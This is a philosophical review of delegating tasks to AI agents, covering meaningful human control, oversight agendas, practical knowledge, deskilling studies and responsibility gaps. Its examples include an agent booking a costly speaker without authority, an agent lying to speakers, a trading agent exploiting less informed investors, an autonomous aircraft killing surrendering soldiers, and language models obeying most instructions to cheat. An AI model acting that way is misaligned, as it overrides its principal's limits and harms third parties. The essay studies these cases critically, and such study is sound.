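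They adapt both from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. According to that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors, although he sees a strong reason to go out and help a stranger, fails the first requirement. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

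**Tracking** requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them. The system must also be such that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave the right answers by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

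An AI agent can make the same kind of mistake about its principal. Suppose the organiser has booked famous speakers only when a sponsor paid for them, but the agent has inferred from her emails that she likes famous speakers. As long as the sponsor pays, the agent will choose as she would. If the sponsor withdraws, the agent will keep inviting them at her expense. A year of good bookings would not show that the agent was tracking her reasons.

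On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, it may be enough for a system to track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of its user's. People can disagree about whose reasons are relevant. A system under meaningful human control can also pursue bad goals.

**Tracing** requires that people be able to trace what the system does back to at least one human who understood it well enough, technically and morally. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, the organiser could not control anything while she was asleep, but she had handed over her card before she went to sleep. If she understood then that the agent could spend money without asking her, we can trace the booking to her decision. If the product concealed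 this, we should look for someone at the company that made it.

### Soltanzadeh's objection

Soltanzadeh, who defines agency as impact, thinks this account of control depends on a mistaken picture of how people and machines work together. He thinks tracing makes sense when the human and the machine function independently, but argues that a decision that emerges from their interaction cannot be traced back to either. He also holds that control is a one-way relation in which one party has power over another. He concludes that humans cannot meaningfully be in control when a machine affects a decision in ways that neither its users nor its designers determined.

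He raises a similar objection to tracking. Asking whether a system responds to human reasons seems to assume that people form their reasons before they use technology to act on them. But technology often helps form those reasons, as the ultrasound scan does for the parents in Verbeek's example.

One reply from defenders of meaningful human control is that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people make decisions. They start from Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis, and do not assume that people decide inside their own heads and then operate a separate machine. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper about putting their account into practice, likewise applies the tracking condition to the human–AI system as a whole.

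Tracing also doesn't require us to find one person who made the decision alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. The pilot ought to check beforehand whether the equipment will allow him to do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and the aircraft still kept him from doing his duty, the trace may lead to one of them. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the account is designed for systems that involve many people, and it is satisfied as long as some of them meet both conditions.

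These replies answer the claim that joint decisions are untraceable, but if one well-informed engineer is enough, tracing is easy to satisfy and we learn little about the organiser from it. She could have no idea what her agent can do, and the booking would still be traceable to a developer who knew exactly. With a weapon, it may be reassuring that somebody in the chain understands it, but someone who delegates her own affairs will want to understand the agent herself.

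Soltanzadeh's point about reasons is harder to answer. Suppose the agent has shortlisted mainly well-known people for months, and the organiser has gradually come to think that a good series needs famous names. The agent now tracks her reasons perfectly, but it helped to produce them. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be her own would exclude brainwashing and strong nudging, but a shortlist is neither, and human advisers influence us in the same way. The defenders can reply that influence alone doesn't remove control, but they still need to explain how much influence would.

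The objection applies less to standing delegation than to close collaboration. When a programmer and a coding agent revise the same function thirty times in an hour, it may be impossible to say who decided what. On the night of the cancellation, the organiser and her agent did not interact. She had written the instruction earlier, and the agent chose the speaker by itself. Their contributions are fairly easy to trace because they came at different times, but the long gap between her instruction and the booking is a difficulty.

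### Setting the terms in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that control can lie mainly in what a principal does before and after the agent acts. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, declining some meetings and scheduling others. If she approved each message, she would gain nothing from the agent. If she only checked the results occasionally, she might not notice harm until it was done.

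In an example from Baum and colleagues, an agent declines several meetings in a week for a research leader, each for a good reason: the slot is taken, or the topic is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students. The research leader cares a great deal about supervising them. The agent responds to what Baum and colleagues call proximal reasons, which concern the act at hand, but misses her distal reasons, which are the longer-term plans, values and duties of her role.

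A human secretary would learn a principal's expectations through colleagues and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't be relied on to do so, and that the principal should therefore write them down in a "normative agenda". The agenda states the purposes of the delegation, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand the decision back. Because the principal can't foresee everything, she periodically reviews what the agent has done and revises the agenda. She may also learn something about her own priorities from the review. For example, a research leader might never have thought to write down that students come first until she saw how many the agent had turned away.

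The organiser of the lecture series could write in the agenda that the purpose is to fill ten evenings rather than to book ten famous names, that no speaker may cost more than 600 euros without her approval, and that the agent should telephone her if someone cancels within two days of a talk. In a monthly review, she might then notice that the agent responds to every cancellation by offering more money, a pattern that would be hard to see from one booking. She could correct it by adding a sentence to the agenda.

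On Baum and colleagues' account, the principal must be able to justify the agenda and the care she took in maintaining it, but she need not have controlled or foreseen the particular booking. This also gives another reply to Soltanzadeh, because several people can each have an agenda or a design to justify, even if nobody can say which of them produced the decision.

The approach works only if the agent follows the agenda, the organiser can read the agent's records, and her revisions take effect in time. Baum and colleagues accept that people should therefore put off using high-risk systems that can't meet these requirements. They also admit that an agenda can create an illusion of control, because an organisation may write one and hold regular inspections without changing anything its agents do. They think their requirements make this easier to detect but don't prevent it.

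### What the accounts agree on

There is little disagreement about three conditions. First, the principal must be able to stop the agent or change its terms. Ferreira makes this part of the definition of delegation, and even LookOut's users could dismiss its animated assistant by saying "go away". Second, the agent needs stronger grounds for more serious acts. Designers can express this as Horvitz's cost of a mistake, as Armesto and Kolb's rising threshold, or as a list of occasions for calling the organiser. Third, the principal needs some way to find out what the agent has done so that she can correct it. The organiser met the first condition. She didn't meet the second, because she gave the agent no reason to treat 900 euros differently from 90. She partly met the third, since she did learn of the booking, but too late to stop it.

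The accounts differ over whether a good guess about what someone wants can take the place of her permission. Horvitz's rule allows it, but Ferreira doesn't, and neither do Armesto and Kolb. Urgency lowers the threshold for acting in Horvitz's and Ferreira's accounts, although for Ferreira it never widens what the agent may do. Armesto and Kolb's threshold depends only on how serious the act is, so an agent facing a midnight deadline would need to be as sure of its authority as one with a week to spare.

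Researchers also have not settled who must understand the system, or whether anyone must be able to step in while it acts. *From Assistants to Agents* treats intervention as part of oversight. Baum and colleagues reserve it for occasions the agenda specifies, and expect the principal to do most of her work before and after the system acts. Soltanzadeh would no longer call the arrangement control. If the organiser adds a fee limit and a telephone number to her instruction, she will fix most of what went wrong that night, but these authors would still disagree about whether she is in control of the next booking made while she sleeps.

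## What happens to a person's own agency when an AI system takes the initiative?

A fee limit and a monthly review may keep the organiser in charge of the AI agent, but they leave open how letting it choose the speakers affects her own agency. When she chose them herself, she could explain why she had invited each one, but now she has to look up the reason when a guest asks.

### Knowing what you are doing

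Anscombe thought that people know their own intentional actions in a special way, which she called practical knowledge. A man sketching a robot knows what he is drawing and why without needing to watch his hand. Anscombe compared this knowledge to a shopping list. Suppose a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records everything he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record.

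Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, argue that AI assistance can weaken practical knowledge. In their example, a sketcher has an AI tool draw a robot's arm. If someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can say only that the tool rendered it like that. Watercolour also bleeds unpredictably, but a painter can explain the bleed through her technique. Learning how the tool works wouldn't help the sketcher much, because a mathematical account of why the shading came out dark is not a reason he had for making it dark.

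The organiser is further from the work than the sketcher, who at least asked for an arm. She knows without observation that she is running a lecture series, and why. But she knows about this booking only from the agent's log, which, like the detective's list, records what someone else did. If the log shows a fee of 800 euros and the agent promised the speaker 900, the log needs correcting.

Some philosophers deny that acting intentionally requires practical knowledge. Davidson imagined a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies without knowing whether he is succeeding. If all ten come out, he made them intentionally. So the booking could still be the organiser's intentional action, despite her ignorance, but she can no longer explain part of what happens in her own project.

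### What about human assistants?

This argument might seem to apply equally to an organiser whose secretary books the speakers, since she also has to find out who is coming. Zhang and Varshney reply with the philosopher Ben Laurence's notion of "epistemic deferment". A sailor who hauls a line in a storm may not know what the manoeuvre is for, but he can refer the question to the captain, who knows. The crew acts intentionally because someone suitably placed knows the purpose, and the sailor shares in that intentional action. Zhang and Varshney also allow partners to defer to each other's expertise, so an organiser could defer to her secretary about speakers. They think she can't defer to an AI system, because it has no consciousness and so can't take part in giving and receiving reasons.

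The secretary would know, without consulting a log, why she picked this speaker. But if she resigns the next morning and stops answering her phone, the organiser has no more practical knowledge of the booking than if an AI agent had made it. The difference is that the secretary knew why she was making the booking, whereas nobody may ever have known why an AI agent made it.

How much this matters depends on what we want from the secretary's answer. Presumably we want to learn what actually moved her, and we want our criticism to affect what she does next time. An AI agent that recorded the basis for each booking before making it, and changed its later choices in response to complaints, would provide some of this whether or not it was conscious. Zhang and Varshney would call it a simulation of reason-giving. But they admit they need a stronger argument that an AI system can't be a genuine "other",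 and they leave open whether a person entirely alone could act intentionally.

A castaway can surely build a raft intentionally with no one to exchange reasons with, so not every intentional action requires such a partner. But the castaway can still answer the question "Why?" for himself, while the organiser can't answer it about this booking.

### Depending on others

Many philosophers would deny that depending on someone else is a loss. In their collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar reject the ideal of the self-sufficient individual but keep the ideal of self-government. People learn from others how to govern themselves, and they continue to need others to do it. Disabled people who employ personal assistants have similarly treated independence as deciding what help they get and when, rather than doing without help.

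On this view, it matters which relations support self-government and which damage it. Mackenzie and Stoljar describe three ways oppressive relations can damage it: by shaping what people want and believe, by stunting abilities such as self-reflection and self-direction, and by limiting people's ability to act on what they want. An AI agent could affect the organiser in each of these ways, for better or worse. It could gradually change her taste in speakers. It could leave her judgement unused, or sharpen it by presenting candidates she had never heard of. If she is ill for six months, it could keep a series running that she would otherwise have to cancel.

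*Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* similarly concludes that AI systems can support or undermine a person's agency, the authenticity of her values, and the relationships on which her autonomy depends. Zhang and Varshney also believe that relationships sustain agency, so their disagreement with this view is fairly narrow. They doubt that a relationship with something that lacks understanding can sustain agency, and they recommend AI systems that bring people together. They would have a point if the organiser used to telephone colleagues for suggestions and now never does, even if the speakers are as good as before. We need evidence about people who delegate to find out how common such losses are.

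### What people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Average ratings were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). People chose to delegate the whole task in 15 percent of answers and none of it in 16 percent.

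People who trusted the AI agent more wanted to delegate more. Those who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate somewhat less. Concern about privacy made no difference once the analysis accounted for the other answers.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI system does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find times for appointments but to ask before confirming any. However, participants explicitly asked for review, approval or a final decision in only 8.8 percent of the written answers, while in 48 percent they asked the system to carry out the task or act for them. Those who didn't ask for control may have taken it for granted. The survey was also about imagined agents, so it measured what people expect to care about, which may differ from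 what they miss after a year of delegating.

People don't seem to mind a machine taking initiative in itself. Zafari and Koeszegi (2022), in *Agency in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe an experiment in which participants watched videos of a person and a robot assembling a product together, then answered questions as if they were that person. They viewed the robot more negatively for acting unpredictably on its own only when they felt they had little control over the work.

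### Feeling in control

Asking people whether they feel in control may reveal only what they conclude on reflection. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When someone presses a key and a tone follows, she usually perceives the gap between them as shorter than it was. If her finger moves involuntarily, she perceives the gap as longer. A shortened gap is supposed to indicate that she feels she caused the outcome.

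Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used this measure on people who give a computer instructions. In their main experiment, 50 participants pressed a key that made a synthetic voice say "left" or "right", and a game character then moved that way and won or lost ten points. In one condition, participants chose the direction with the arrow keys. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

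Participants perceived the gap between their key press and the voice as about 42 milliseconds shorter than it was, after a correction for the length of the gap. They did not perceive the gap between the voice and the character's movement as shorter. So they seem to have felt agency over the computer's response to them but not over the movement that followed. Choosing the direction themselves did not change this pattern, but it greatly affected their answers when the researchers asked how far they had caused the movement. They mostly credited themselves when they had chosen the direction with the arrow keys, and mostly didn't when they had pressed the space bar. An earlier experiment with 36 people, in which a square moved around without consequences, also found that this perceived shortening, known as binding, weakened along the chain of events.

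This fading also occurs when people delegate to other people. When Roland Pfister and colleagues had one person signal another to act, the leaders didn't show binding for the final outcome either. Whether the partner is a computer seems to matter more when two parties act together. Sukhvinder Obhi and Preston Hall found binding in both members of a human pair, including the one who only followed, but not when the partner was a computer. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports a similar contrast for tasks that require partners to coordinate their movements. Delegating a task may therefore weaken the feeling of agency whether a person or a machine takes it on, while the feeling of "we did it" may be absent only with a machine. This interpretation relies on comparing separate experiments, because Didion and colleagues didn't run a group with human assistants.

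The participants' judgements were more accurate than their feelings, since those who used the arrow keys did control the direction and those who pressed the space bar did not. People can also feel more control than they have, as when gamblers bet more because they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes more generally that people can feel in control when they aren't, and can play a central part without feeling in control.

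Some psychologists doubt that binding measures agency at all, because people also perceive causes and effects as closer together when nobody acted intentionally. The computer in these experiments also took no initiative. It acted within a second of each key press, whereas the organiser's agent acted months after her instruction.

### Leaving the details to the machine

People sometimes prefer not to know exactly what they are doing. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 participants each saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program do it for them.

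| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study with 801 people let them choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results among them were nearly the same.

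The last figure looks worse than it is because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been classed as honest about 14 percent of the time. But the effect also appeared when Köbis and colleagues ignored these categories and looked at the size of the reported rolls.

Anscombe's question "Why?" helps to explain the pattern. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" can't avoid knowing that she is cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can say that she wanted a good result and left the rest to the program. She has conveniently given up some practical knowledge. Köbis and colleagues similarly suspect that setting only a goal makes it easier for people to deny their intentions, even to themselves. But participants' answers about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern, so this remains an interpretation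 of what people did. The experiments measured requests to cheat, not how much control people felt.

When 390 other participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they said that about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. There was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. In a similar experiment about tax, people who instructed a machine wanted it to declare 82.9 percent of their income, compared with 85.0 percent for those who instructed a human. Human and machine agents differed far more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent.

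On a relational view of autonomy, a principal with a compliant machine loses not only her honesty but also the pushback that makes her decide what she wants. A secretary who refuses to lie for her, for example, makes her decide whether she really wants the lie. But human delegates don't always make principals behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which principals tended to choose the human agents who would give the least to others. The paper itself finds that delegating to artificial agents can make people more cooperative when a group has to avert a shared loss. Much of the effect of delegating to a machine seems to depend on what the principal has to specify.

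### When the agent's choices feel like your own

Köbis's participants may have cheated more because the program's acts felt less like theirs. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft, warns of the opposite danger, that a well-fitted system's acts will feel like the user's own. (It calls this feeling "proxy agency", whereas Ludwig uses the term for cases in which one party's act counts as another's.) In its example, an AI agent has learned from three years of an investor's trades and trades as she would, so she approves everything. As competition gets tougher, the agent starts to exploit less informed investors in thinly traded shares. Even if she sees these trades, they look to her like her own strategy doing well, and nothing prompts her to ask whether they are wrong.

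The draft predicts that if an AI system fits its user well, her sense of agency will not drop at first as the system takes over more of the work, and that until it does, she will be slow to override harmful behaviour. It bases this partly on the extended mind thesis and partly on experiments in which people felt more agency when an action was easy to select.

An experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues gives this some support. Participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides, while someone standing behind them put her arms through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over her arms, especially if they heard instructions for each movement beforehand. An AI agent that announces what it is about to do might create the same impression of control.

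The experiments by Didion and colleagues count somewhat against the draft. Participants using the arrow keys steered towards the points in 99 percent of trials, and the computer followed their commands exactly. What they got matched what they wanted almost perfectly, yet binding did not extend to the character's movement. This match may have affected their judgements, but it didn't affect what they felt. The comparison is limited, though, because the computer had not been trained on three years of their decisions.

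An action can also closely match what a person wants without feeling like her own. If a husband orders the dish his wife would have chosen, she can be delighted without thinking that she ordered it. Perhaps the investor just trusts her agent and has stopped checking. Researchers could test this by telling such investors about the people who lost money and asking who did it. Investors who felt the trades were their own should say "I did", while those who merely trusted the agent should say that the agent did. *Owning what one did not make*, which is about creative work with AI, predicts that people who feel more agency over a work will also feel more answerable for it. This is compatible with the draft's warning, because someone can be ready to answer for her trades and still not notice that they harm anyone.

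### Keeping the skill

People can be in control of a task, and feel in control, while losing the ability to do it themselves. Yan and Gašević (2026), in *Agentivism*, distinguish assisted performance from durable capability, which a person can still use when support is reduced. In most experiments on the subject, researchers give people an AI system for a while, then test them without it.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave online participants access to GPT-5 for about a dozen fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) contrasts this trial with one by Contractor and Reyes that had the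 opposite result.

Two other studies followed doctors at work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced a system that points out suspicious growths. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, observed Norwegian doctors before they had such a system, while they used it, and after they gave it up.

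| Study | People | Performance without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 305 adults | Solved 57% of problems; those who never had AI solved 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | Solved 71%; those who never had AI solved 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Scored 17% lower than those who learned without AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 adults and students | Scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those without AI |
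| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors | Found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors | No significant change |

The first experiment by Liu and colleagues exaggerated the loss. They excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second experiment they tested everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to six percentage points.

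How people used the system seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about as many as the people who never had AI. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations. Using logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that later skill depended more on how much people kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they asked for help. Participants in all these studies chose how to use the system, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

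*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that sessions like these can't show that a skill is permanently lost. It also cites a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, in which those who took up AI had higher homework scores but lower scores in closed-book exams. That study didn't assign AI at random, but it makes a lasting effect more plausible. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes students training at a game, some of whom could ask an AI system for help whenever they liked. Those with this option still did worse weeks after the training had ended. Several had realised that the help was bad for them but still asked for it when they faced a difficult position, so they were governing themselves badly by their own standards.

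The evidence that AI deskills doctors is weaker than headlines suggested. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, critics of the Polish study noted that the before and after patient groups differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of growths found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. The experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before they had the system and in 27.2 percent after they stopped using it.

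This is good news for doctors, but we can learn little from it about standing delegation. A doctor with such a system still guides the instrument and studies the screen all day, so she keeps practising, whereas the organiser no longer chooses speakers. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how a skill can fade in these circumstances as acts of delegation accumulate, even if each one is reasonable.

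### What should the organiser do?

The organiser was right when she objected the next morning that she had not chosen this speaker. Her instruction was more like pressing the space bar than an arrow key, since it started something without setting the direction. But unlike participants who had only the space bar, she could have given a more specific instruction. If she feels that the booking had nothing to do with her, she underestimates the control she had.

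After a year she is more likely to make the opposite mistake. The agent will have learned her taste, so its bookings will seldom surprise her, and she may think this means she is in control. She should therefore keep doing the monthly review even when nothing feels wrong.

The instruction "Keep the series running" also resembles the dial in Köbis's experiments, because it sets a goal without specifying how to reach it. The agent might tell a speaker that the hall is always full when it is usually half empty. The organiser never asked for that lie and may prefer not to hear about it, but she can forbid such lies in her instruction. In those experiments, adding an explicit ban on the particular lie to the user's message reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did.

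None of these studies followed people who handed over a whole activity for a year, so she has to guess what she will forget. She may be happy to forget how to word an invitation, but not how to judge speakers if that is why she runs the series. She could spend an hour or two drawing up her own shortlist for some of the evenings before she looks at the agent's. She would then have her own answer when a guest asks why she invited a speaker. It would also protect her power to dismiss the agent, which would be of little use if she no longer knew who gives a good talk or what they charge.

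## Who is responsible when agency is shared?

An organiser who keeps up her own judgement of speakers can still find that her AI agent has done something she neither chose nor expected. So far this has cost her 900 euros, which she probably has to pay no matter who was at fault. But owing money is different from being morally responsible. Parents may have to pay for a neighbour's window that their child broke, for example, even if they are not to blame. Some philosophers think that when a learning machine does harm, sometimes nobody is morally responsible, although somebody ought to be.

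### The argument for a gap

Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what candles do. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, uses this contrast to explain how people normally divide responsibility for machines. The operator of a complicated machine learns from its manual what to expect from it. This gives her control over the machine and therefore makes her responsible for it.

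A machine that keeps learning after delivery upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after leaving the factory. Such systems learn by trial and error, so they will make some errors even if nobody made a mistake building them.

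Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for what it has learned to do would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer who sent the aircraft would be responsible if it were merely inaccurate, like artillery. But if it really chose its own target, punishing him would mean punishing him for a decision he did not control.

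The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and punish it only if it can suffer. Its suffering would have to matter to us enough that, if the machine turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. If they did, armies would lose their main reason for building them, because destroying a machine would be as bad as the death of a soldier.

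We can put the argument together as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. The makers of a learning system lack control over some of what it does.
3. The people who use it lack control over this too.
4. The system itself cannot be responsible.
5. If no party is responsible when we consider each one separately, nobody is responsible.
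6. For some of the harm that such systems do, somebody ought to be responsible.

So there are some harms for which somebody ought to be responsible but nobody is. Matthias thinks society can't realistically do without learning machines, so morality and law will have to adapt. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it.

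Outside war, it is less obvious that somebody always ought to be responsible. Matthias himself mentions a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so when the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame. A missed meeting seems similar. A responsibility gap is more disturbing when the harm is serious and looks like the result of a decision.

### Who was in charge?

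Nyholm argues that the makers and users of today's machines do have control over them. He points out that unpredictability alone excuses nobody, since someone who switches on a dangerous device knowing that it behaves randomly is responsible for the damage. People would escape responsibility only if a machine acted independently of them, and he thinks that current machines work under human supervision, towards goals that humans set.

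He compares them to a child who robs a bank with an adult, on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. The adult is clearly the responsible one.

Nyholm applies this to two cases based on real crashes in 2016. In the first case, a passenger supervises a self-driving car, and Nyholm holds the passenger responsible. Tesla took a similar position after a customer died in a collision with a lorry, stating that the customer is "always in control and responsible". In the second case, the car's makers monitor how it drives and update it to suit their own judgement, and Nyholm holds mainly the makers responsible. Google accepted some responsibility when one of its test cars hit a bus.

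He proposes five questions for identifying who is responsible. He wrote them for cars and military robots, but we can also ask them about the lecture series.

| Nyholm's question | In the lecture series |
|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls the system while it runs by itself? | The organiser, though nobody was watching that night |
| Who can start it, take over or at least stop it? | The organiser, and the company that runs the service |
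| Whose preferences does its way of working follow? | The organiser's about the goal, and probably the company's about when to ask before spending |
| Who is better placed to observe what it does? | The organiser for her own bookings, the company for patterns across customers |
| Who understands roughly how it works? | Mainly the company |

The answers point to two parties who have never worked together. Nyholm recognises this difficulty but doesn't resolve it. He adds that people's roles and rights, such as ownership, can also make them responsible. This differs from the gap Matthias described, in which no one is a candidate for responsibility. But someone the agent has harmed may be no better off if the organiser and the company blame each other. Nyholm accepts that a real gap would exist if a machine escaped human control altogether.

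The robbery comparison is less helpful when the adult has delegated the initiative. Suppose he tells the child to get some money by Friday, leaves a gun on the table and goes to bed. The child decides to rob a bank. We would still blame the adult, but for leaving a child with a gun and a vague instruction rather than for planning a robbery. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment made a similar distinction between ordering a crime and asking only for money.

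### Responsible for using it

If we blame people for delegating to a machine, we may not need to treat the machine as a partner. Köhler, who regards supervised machines as instruments, points out that people have long used instruments that act by themselves, such as police dogs and horses. When a police dog bites the wrong person, we know roughly who is responsible without a theory of collaboration between dogs and officers.

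Breeders and trainers have to prepare a dog for its job, make sure a handler can control it, and warn buyers about the risks. Handlers have to learn those risks, protect bystanders, and avoid treating the dog in ways that make it more dangerous. Köhler gives the makers and users of AI systems similar but stricter duties, because they have more control over a machine than anyone has over a dog.

On this account, a person can be responsible for a particular outcome she didn't control, as long as she controlled whether she used the instrument and could have found out how risky it was. This rejects the gap argument's first premise. A strong chess program's moves are unpredictable but harmless. An officer who sends out an armed robot knowing that its behaviour is just as unpredictable is reckless, partly because of that unpredictability.

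When everyone has been careful, the risk was low and the harm is fairly minor, Köhler would call the harm an accident and deny that anybody ought to be responsible for it. Somebody may still have to pay for it. In one proposal that Nyholm discusses, everyone who uses a self-driving car would share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, since they all impose the same risk and it is a matter of luck whose car hits someone. Nyholm worries that this would leave what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, because people who have lost a relative tend to want a wrongdoer to punish. But wanting someone to punish doesn't show that anyone deserves it, since people also look for culprits after earthquakes.

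Sparrow's bombing example is harder for Köhler to handle. Köhler can say that even a small risk of a massacre needs a very good justification, and that whoever took the risk without one is responsible. The soldiers' families would then learn who had risked their relatives' lives, but they would not find anyone who had decided to kill them. If Sparrow is right that the families are owed such a person, Köhler's account doesn't provide one.

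The comparison with dogs also assumes that users can learn the risks. An officer knows what a dog might do, because a dog's behaviour is limited and changes slowly. An AI agent with an email account and a payment card can do far more, and its maker may update it overnight. This makes the maker's duty to warn more important than a dog breeder's, and it limits what we can reasonably expect the organiser to know.

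### Noah's wristband

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, the sociologist Kropp and the child psychiatrist Renner (2026) say they think it is a mistake to look for a responsible person on one side or the other, as each answer so far has done. They explain their view with a case that condenses observations from research on sensors in psychotherapy.

Noah is at kindergarten when the pandemic reaches Germany in 2020. His mother is pregnant, and he learns to wash his hands so conscientiously that the family can rely on him. Two years later, the washing has become a compulsion. He wants a sink his father doesn't use, and the household adapts to his rules. Three years after that, he is in therapy, and his family can join a study of a smart wristband. It measures skin conductance and variations in heart rate, and gently signals when his stress rises, so he can use what he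 has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over. Noah is eager to try it. His mother hopes for a calmer home, but his father fears the boy will come to depend on a device that nobody has fully tested.

The case is meant to challenge the idea that people act and machines merely react. Noah began washing as a reasonable precaution but now does it almost automatically, while the wristband may learn to adjust its own thresholds. If the treatment works, the device will help him make conscious decisions again. Kropp and Renner call this co-agency between Noah, the wristband and his therapists. None of them fully controls the result. The therapists understand little about how the sensor data are processed, and the engineers depend on what psychologists believe about compulsion.

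Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises only within this network and that no single party can take on all of it. They therefore reject the assumption that nobody is responsible if we can't find a responsible party by considering each one separately. They also distinguish responsibility, which concerns what someone ought to do in the future, from accountability, which concerns what has already happened. Both depend on people attributing them to one another, and society could hardly manage without these attributions.

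This describes the clinic well. But if the wristband makes Noah worse, his parents may want to know whom to call, and holding "the network" responsible doesn't give them a person to contact.

### Can anyone demand an answer?

Kropp and Renner recognise that therapists, technicians and families may each fail to feel responsible because they assume that someone else is. That assumption becomes easier as the network grows. *Moral agency without responsibility?* (Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) lists eight candidates for responsibility when an AI system harms someone, such as a job applicant whom it wrongly rejects: the system, its users, their managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers, and the developers of the underlying algorithm. Each human candidate has an excuse. For instance, the users may have had to use a system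 they didn't understand, and the engineers couldn't foresee what it would learn.

Fritz and colleagues make a related objection to Verbeek, who places moral agency in the combination of people and technology. If a person's intentions and freedom result from the combination, it is hard to identify an individual who is responsible for what the combination did. They think we have to start with human freedom, even though technology always influences how people use that freedom.

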